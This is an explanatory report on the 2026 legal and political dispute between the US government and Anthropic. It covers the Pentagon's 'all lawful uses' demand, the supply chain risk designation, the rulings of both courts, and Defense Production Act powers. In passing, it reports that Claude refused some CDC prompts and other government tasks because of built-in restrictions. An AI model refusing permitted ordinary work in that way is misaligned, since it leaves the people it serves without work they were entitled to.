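# Government Pressure on AI Companies and the Risk of Concentrated State Power

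## What the concern is and how the argument runs

Companies that develop advanced AI models decide how the models behave, who may use them and for which purposes. Governments buy and regulate these models and in some cases depend on them, and officials sometimes want the companies to decide differently. Early in 2026, several American writers began to warn that a government that can make one AI company change its rules for one purpose may be able to do so again, for other purposes and with other companies. They warned that this could eventually lead to concentrated state power, in which those who control the government face few effective checks from courts, legislatures, companies, officials or voters.

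Most of the recent evidence comes from two disputes between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both sides have an interest in promoting their own version of events, so court records are better evidence than either side's statements. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the first events as undisputed. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the company. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, and on February 24 Hegseth gave it three days to drop them. It refused.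 On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. The written designation followed on March 3. Anthropic sued in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington on March 9, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and on April 8 the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. A separate dispute began on June 12, when the government barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both off for everyone. The government lifted those controls on June 30, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*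 (Bove, 2026) reported Fable 5's return the next day. The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, but on September 25 the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon under a different statute. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on October 13. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the administration opposed the request on November 18, and the case was still open in late November.

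### What a developer decides

Developer policy covers any decision an AI company makes about how its models are trained, what they refuse, who may use them and for what. The California court described Anthropic's policy for Claude. Anthropic first trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. It then adds safeguards to the commercial version that detect, in real time, activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a limited monitor that cannot affect what the model does and records risk scores Anthropic cannot see.

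The usage policy is the contractual part, in which customers agree not to use a model for certain purposes. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. A company also decides who gets access to its models. In April 2026, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work.

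A demand can therefore target a usage policy or the model itself. Dropping a line from the policy takes a contract amendment and leaves the model unchanged. Changing what the model has learned to do means training a replacement, since developers cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, and the change then affects everyone who uses the new version.

Governments have several reasons to want such changes, some of them mundane. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and no one made threats. Dependence is a weightier reason. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to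 withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. The two judges in the majority there reasoned similarly. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

Officials may also object to companies setting any limits at all, on the ground that this is a job for elected leaders. The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a blunter version of this argument. In the podcaster Rob Wiblin's summary, Thompson argues that if AI is as powerful as its developers claim, a company that builds it is building a rival center of power, which no government will tolerate.

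Critics worry about a different reason, which is that a company's restriction may block something officials want to do and the law does not yet forbid. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so "lawful" would permit more than it used to. This argument concerns what could happen, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, reports in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that administration officials denied any imminent plan for either prohibited use and said they objected to the principle of private limits.

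### Four things a government can do

A government that dislikes a company's terms can buy from another company. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon shortly after Hegseth's February 27 announcement. The California court treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its vendor as undisputed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted a different supplier. The rejected company loses a customer, which is an ordinary business risk.

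The government can also publish a general rule that applies to every company in a class. Hegseth's January 9 memo is an example, since it covered all of the Pentagon's AI contracts. Such a rule may be unwise, but companies can read it in advance and argue against it, and their competitors face the same terms.

Officials issue a case-by-case order to one company at their own discretion, as they did with the export order of June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and did not specify the security concern behind it. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The public learned of the order from Anthropic. A post from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian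 think tank, criticized the government over the lack of publicity and advance notice. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted that power to rest on a statute with a transparent process.

The fourth option is to threaten a company until it changes its policy. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that if the company did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from partnering with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court noted that these threats were inconsistent,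 since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. But the threats could work without being consistent or even lawful, because a company that gives in by the deadline never finds out whether a judge would have stopped the government. Lawyers use the term "jawboning" for government pressure that relies on threats or persuasion rather than a binding order.

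Only the case-by-case order and the threat are central to the concern, because in both, officials choose the target and decide how much to harm it. In practice the categories overlap. Hegseth's memo was a general rule, and six weeks later he used a threat to enforce it against one company. A workable test for telling them apart is how much a company loses by refusing. Under the memo alone, a company that refused would lose Pentagon work. Under the directive of February 27, Anthropic also stood to lose civilian agencies as customers, along with any private firm that did business with the military, even if that firm's business with Anthropic was unrelated to defense. Ball draws a similar line. He thinks the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and written a procurement clause forbidding such restrictions in classified work, including those that reach it through subcontractors. Either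 step would have addressed its stated worry with far less harm.

### Who raised the concern, and in what terms

The earliest version of the concern was about procedure. On February 20, four days before the ultimatum, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that the threat of designation was extreme, but that the deeper problem was ad hoc haggling over rules that Congress should write.

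A week later Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) warned that the designation would "set a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government." Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting its own dispute as one that affected every company. Giovanni Rocco, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was not a party to the dispute, quoted a colleague who also called the designation a dangerous precedent. Anthropic meant a practical precedent, an example that changes what officials attempt and what companies expect. In February there was no legal precedent, meaning a court ruling that guides later rulings. By October Anthropic was worried about legal precedent too. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes the company's argument that the appeals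 ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

In the Cato Institute's *Expert Available* (2026), a release dated March 2, technology policy fellow Jennifer Huddleston argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other companies what the government was willing to do to force changes in their products. She added that foreign governments might copy the method and make their own demands of American firms, a point mostly missing from the other early statements.

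Ball's essay, also from March 2, goes furthest, and Ball's background gives it some weight. According to the Hoover Institution, Ball had been the main staff drafter of the same administration's AI Action Plan. Ball concedes to the Pentagon that the military probably should not accept policy limits from a contractor, although two administrations had accepted these. Ball objects to the penalty, and paraphrases its message to every company as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business." Ball treats this as an attack on private property and compares it to a hypothetical case in which the military asks Google to sell it individual search records from around the world and threatens a designation if Google declines. Ball does not expect that to happen but sees no difference in principle. Ball ends by asking who should control frontier AI, and warns readers not to assume that government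 control is the same as democratic control.

### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument step by step. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The government has leverage over AI developers, meaning that it can impose costs on them, or withhold benefits, in order to change what they do.
2. It uses that leverage to bring about a compelled change, one that a company makes because of a legal order or a credible threat and would not have made by free agreement.
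3. The success makes further demands easier.
4. The demands reach other companies and other subjects.
5. Control over AI developers removes checks on state power.

Each premise can fail separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. As an illustration, someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33 percent chance. If the fourth premise fails, government pressure may still have done a good deal of harm to one company and its customers, but it will not have produced concentrated state power.

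Government leverage fails when a company can afford to refuse. Anthropic told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The judges refused to suspend the designation and called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." Both descriptions could be accurate, but a smaller firm might not survive the same loss.

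The evidence from 2026 for the second premise is mixed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions during the contract talks, but it kept two and went to court when the threat arrived, so the ultimatum did not produce the change Hegseth wanted. It is harder to say whether the earlier concessions were voluntary, since the Pentagon was already insisting that Anthropic drop every restriction. The June order had an immediate effect, but it affected only access to two models, for less than three weeks.

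The third premise may not hold, because officials whose demand succeeds could still be less eager to try again if they lose a useful supplier or a court case over it. Courts have so far ruled both ways, and the Washington ruling may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. A version of the premise could also hold even when a demand fails. If Huddleston is right, other companies learn as much from seeing a company suffer for refusing as from seeing one give in.

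The fourth premise would fail if the demands stayed within military contracts, or if the other companies never objected to them. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. A vendor that accepts "all lawful uses" because it is content with the clause has not yielded to pressure, but outsiders can't easily distinguish it from one that kept quiet after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

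The last premise is the largest step. A government could make every AI company in the country comply and still have to answer to judges, legislators and voters. The conclusion follows only if compliant AI either lets officials do things that previously required the cooperation of people who might refuse, or weakens the institutions that would otherwise stop them. Ball gives mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses at issue in the Pentagon dispute, as examples of AI that a government could turn against its own citizens' liberties.

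## Blacklisting a supplier: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Until early 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. The fullest account of the relationship is Judge Rita Lin's August 27 order in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In June 2025 Claude received the government's highest cloud security certifications for unclassified data, and in July the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare were in force throughout. According to Lin, the Pentagon identified no supply chain risk in the company before March 2, 2026, three days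 after Hegseth announced the designation.

### From contract to ultimatum

The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon first demanded "all lawful uses" during talks about putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated by email and traded drafts of contract language. Amodei's reasons for keeping the last two restrictions were largely technical. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and it feared that using Claude for mass surveillance would collect more information about Americans than the Pentagon intended. The company also objected on principle because it regarded these limits as essential to its founding purpose.

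Hegseth's January 9 memorandum made the Pentagon's position in this negotiation department policy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." Both sides then argued their case in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

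The only detailed account of the February 24 meeting comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." He said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave the ultimatum and threatened, as the alternative, to use the Defense Production Act. On February 26, Amodei answered in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

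### Three measures of different reach

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered "EVERY Federal Agency" in a Truth Social post to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology." The ban was permanent and included agencies with no national security role, although the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase Claude out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. Agencies began to comply that day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use a Claude model.

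A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth extended the exclusion to private companies. He announced on X that no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering email.

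The formal designations were much narrower. Hegseth signed two letters, both dated March 3. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026), one relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which concerns the Pentagon's national security systems, and the other on 41 U.S.C. 4713, which applies across federal procurement. Together they barred Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon, either directly or through a contractor's work for the department. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from every system and network.

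Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, after the decision had been made and on the first business day after the two posts. The memo contains the government's entire rationale in the California case. In it, he warned that the Pentagon would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party." Yet on the morning of March 4, after the designations had been signed, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

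### How a contractor ban adds pressure

If the Pentagon had only cancelled the July 2025 agreement, Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." That is at least ten times as much, so nearly all of the loss would have come from other business.

Lin called Hegseth's order a secondary boycott, meaning one that punishes third parties for dealing with the target. Forced to choose, a firm that depends on military contracts will normally give up Claude, since it can switch to another model more easily than it can replace the Pentagon as a customer. Anthropic then loses a customer that had no complaint about the product and can't win it back with a lower price or a better model, while the government bears almost none of the cost.

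The ban does not have to be lawful to have this effect. In court the government conceded that no statute authorized it and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin replied that the Pentagon has wide freedom to pick its contractors, so it could enforce the ban by "quietly declining to enter into future contracts" with firms that ignored it. Those firms could not reliably know whether it would. Several law firms sent alerts suggesting that defense contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

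There is some direct evidence of damage. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had fears or doubts about associating with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency, from Claude to a competitor's model. Anthropic forecast that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon.

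Anthropic made the forecasts itself. The government offered no rival estimate, but it cited reports that the company's revenue grew in the spring and that its valuation rose. Lin gave those reports little weight because her preliminary injunction, issued on March 26 and effective April 2, had suspended all three measures in her case. Her reasoning is fair, but the injunction also meant that the contractor ban lasted only about five weeks, so nobody observed its full effect. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company says the blacklisting has already cost it billions in lost business. Lin's order supports a forecast of that size, but the individual losses it documents are far smaller.

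The courts described the harm very differently. One outside brief had called the measures "attempted corporate murder." In the March injunction, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin wrote that they might not be murder but that "the evidence shows that they would cripple Anthropic." Thirteen days later, the appeals court in Washington called the risk "relatively contained." Mondaq notes that it still accepted that Anthropic faced "some degree of irreparable harm", since the company could not recover its losses from the government if it won later. Part of the difference is that Lin was reviewing the government-wide order and the contractor ban, while the Washington judges were reviewing only the section 4713 designation.

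### The two statutes

Congress wrote both laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems. It passed the older one in 2010, when it worried that a globalized technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack. The newer one is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
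| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious introduction of unwanted functions, or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious introduction of unwanted functions, extraction of data, or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Hostile intent | Necessary, according to Judge Lin | Unnecessary, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems and the technology that contractors supply for them | An agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
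| Notice | To committees of Congress; no standard advance procedure for the supplier | To the supplier beforehand, with a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Court of review | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |

Both laws require the official to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available." Neither law lets the Pentagon forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier, so the government could not defend Hegseth's post.

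Anthropic sued twice on the same day because Congress barred every court except the D.C. Circuit from reviewing an exclusion under section 4713 (see the last row of the table). Lin therefore had no power over the section 4713 designation, and the appeals court was not reviewing her decision. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) notes that a company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit.

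### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on three main grounds, the first of which was retaliation. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Even then, the government can win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

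The government argued that the case involved only a refusal to accept a contract term, not speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had also explained publicly why it refused, and the proper limits on military AI are a matter of public concern. She found from the officials' own words that they were reacting to what Anthropic said and how it said it. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of "sanctimonious rhetoric." Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin added that nobody at the Pentagon had spoken of a supply chain risk until the negotiations became public, and that the measures came one day after Amodei's statement.

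Lin's reasoning is weaker on whether the government would have acted anyway. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he would designate it if it did not sign by the deadline, which suggests that signing would have prevented the designation and that the refusal caused it. Lin answered that the government's negotiators were still working toward a deal on March 4, and might well have reached one, while its leaders publicly punished the company for its criticism. She also relied on a filing in which the government's lawyers worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." On that theory, accepting the clause would not have protected the company.

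Courts usually give the government more latitude in managing its own contractors. Lin refused to apply that looser standard to a ban that also covered companies' private dealings, and said Anthropic would win even under it. At the hearing, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no when asked whether officials could terminate a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president.

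The second ground was due process. A company has a right to notice and a hearing when the government both damages its reputation and takes away its legal eligibility for public contracts. Lin relied in part on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which found that the government owed such notice to Hesai, which it had labeled a Chinese military company. She saw no emergency that excused the government from giving Anthropic notice.

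Advance notice could have changed the result, because Michael's memo rested on a technical mistake. He had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change on its own, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test any replacement before it is used. Michael repeated the claim in a declaration on March 17 but left it out of his next one a week later. By the summer the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

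Lin's third ground was section 3252 itself, which she read as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms." She reasoned that a supplier does not become an "adversary" by insisting on its terms, because otherwise the word would place no limit on the secretary. The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record described any, and his letters to Congress lacked the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract.

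Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against several agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. But she concluded that the designation and the contractor ban should be set aside and that a permanent injunction was warranted, with the details to follow in a separate order. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported on October 12 that Lin's court had granted the permanent injunction and that the case had seen no further action. The government had appealed the preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

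### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

At the May 19 argument in Washington, judges raised the operational risk that worries the America First Policy Institute. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box." The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026), and the court combined Anthropic's challenge to that decision with the original case.

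On September 25 Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The main dispute was over the meaning of "manipulate." Anthropic argued that the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that the law covered only hostile conduct. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority noticed that Congress had used the word twice in the definition and decided that it did not imply a bad motive in both places. They took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", a phrase that The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes from Anthropic's later petition.

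On that reading, training a model to refuse a task is manipulation. Katsas's opinion for the court begins from Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent uses it opposes. He granted that the company did so "with noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026), but he thought its intentions were irrelevant.

The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that this created a national security risk. Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion." One was the problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Anthropic had resolved. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. RedState, citing press reports that Anthropic put in the record,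 identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Lin had found the same episode much less serious. An Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, no one had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon before February 27 that the company had no objection.

The two courts also disagreed about what Anthropic can do to a model. Lin considered the deployed model, where the usage policy is only a written promise. Katsas considered the next one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his view that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage." Both descriptions are accurate, since Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model but decides how to train its replacement. The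 judges differed on how far to trust the Pentagon's testing to catch an unwanted refusal before the new model goes into use. Lin thought the government had given no reason to doubt that testing.

On procedure, the majority accepted that the Pentagon had acted under urgent conditions. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's critical analysis of the ruling, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), says the judges pointed to the start of the war with Iran within days of the dispute. They also concluded that an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. This reasoning is doubtful, because it makes a missing hearing easier to excuse the more firmly an official has already made up his mind. Lin had rejected a similar argument and held that better information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

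The majority rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", and that the company's support for AI regulation played no part.

Henderson thought the majority had given the secretary a power that Congress never intended. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." In her view Congress had passed the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product was something else. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition, which appears to be a slip.)

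Her concern is hard to dismiss. Many other companies train models to decline certain requests, and under the majority's definition they all manipulate their products. The definition therefore does little to distinguish dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones, and the main remaining limit is the official's own finding that exclusion is necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would qualify if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. The law firm also suggests that criticizing the government might now be enough for a designation, but this goes further than the ruling, which depended on the refusal of a contract term.

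### How both rulings can stand

The decisions are compatible as a matter of statute. Lin decided that Anthropic was not "an adversary" that might "subvert" a system, while the appeals court decided that it was a "person" that might "manipulate" a product. Katsas relied on this difference in wording to explain why the outcomes could differ.

Lin's ruling removed the broadest measures, but the appeals court left the narrowest one in place. Civilian agencies may use Claude again, and defense contractors may buy it for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The Pentagon can still keep it out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that some contractors must still identify where they use Anthropic products for government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. The firm expects the answer to vary from case to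 case on whether this extends to a contractor's general office software.

The rulings are much harder to reconcile on the facts. The same official signed both designations on the same day, after the same dispute. Lin concluded that he was punishing speech, while Katsas found "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation, as quoted by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The orders don't contradict each other because each court was judging a different action, and the D.C. Circuit has no authority over a district court in California. Lin's conclusion seems strongest for the February 27 posts, which were full of complaints about Anthropic's attitude and went far beyond any military need. It is weaker for a narrow exclusion from Pentagon work, which an official who cared only about the contract term might also have ordered.

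### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic argues in the petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor." The company also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's notice requirement, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's earlier due process decisions, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

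A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their objection that "the designation decision came first, with rationales supplied after the fact." They also noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity. Lin had cited similar evidence, including April news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, and thought it inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

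The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, Foretek reported. That claim is difficult to reconcile with a ruling that governs how every federal agency reads the word "manipulate", although the government can fairly say that the facts were unusual. Full-court rehearings are rare, but on November 20 Morse predicted one here, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings in favor of the executive. At that time, the court had not announced a decision, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in force.

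## Ordering a company to supply: the Defense Production Act

Designating Anthropic a supply chain risk kept Claude out of the Pentagon. On February 24, Hegseth had also threatened to order the company to supply the Pentagon with the model without its two restrictions. He proposed to do this under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed less than three months into the Korean War.

### What the Act allows

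The original Act gave the president seven kinds of authority. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let four expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property, cap wages and prices, and settle labor disputes. The other three, Titles I, III and VII, remain in force.

Title I lets the government force a company to do business with it. Under the priorities power, the government puts a rating on an order, and the supplier must fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The Pentagon does this regularly, including for software. The broader allocation power lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense, and the same section lets him require a company to accept a contract it is capable of performing. The government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean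 War, and both the Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Officials have otherwise barely used allocation since the 1950s, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which draws on research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court. Judges have therefore had few chances to define its limits.

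It is also unclear what a president must establish first. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says that all of Title I requires two findings, that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without badly disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires them only for controls on a material's general distribution in that market, so an order to supply one model to the Pentagon might not need them. If it did, the government would struggle to show that Claude is scarce, because Anthropic can copy a model (though not the chips that run it) at little cost, and Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors.

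Under Title III, the president can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand production. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027. The purposes have become very broad. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration said it would use the Act's funding to increase oil refining and lower fuel prices. Writing for the Cato Institute, Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties now use the law as a general-purpose tool for subsidizing industries they favor. No AI developer has to take such money, but if one came to depend on it, the government could pressure that company by threatening to withhold it.

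Title VII contains the Act's definitions and several powers. One lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among companies. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that President Trump invoked this power in June 2026 to get munitions makers to work together on shortages. Another lets the government demand information from companies, even those that don't sell to it.

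Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The Act also protects companies that obey. If a company delays a customer's order to fill the government's first, the customer cannot collect damages for the delay.

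### Three orders the Pentagon could give

The easiest order to defend would require Anthropic to serve the Pentagon before other customers, using the Claude model it already sells. The statute plainly covers this, and Anthropic could raise only minor objections, such as disputing that a particular job served national defense. It would have almost no free speech claim, since serving one customer before another expresses no opinion. But such an order would have been little use to Hegseth. The Pentagon already had Claude, and federal rules let a supplier reject a rated order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale." Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.

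Hegseth more likely had in mind an order for the same model without the contractual limits. The government would argue that the product is the same because the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and abilities don't change. It would rely on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them, so the government is demanding a new product. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger case because the allocation language is so broad.

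The later lawsuits complicate both positions. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions, which supports the government's claim that removing them would not change the product. But the majority in the Washington case was worried about restrictions trained into future models. Deleting a contract clause would not remove those, so the government would have to demand changes to the model.

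If the government ordered Anthropic to drop its contractual limits, the company's free speech objection would be fairly weak. A usage policy mainly governs what the customer does, and a company that loses it can still publicly criticize the customer's conduct. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it challenged the government's motive. Lin concluded that officials had imposed the other measures to punish the company's criticism, and an order issued for the same reason would also be vulnerable.

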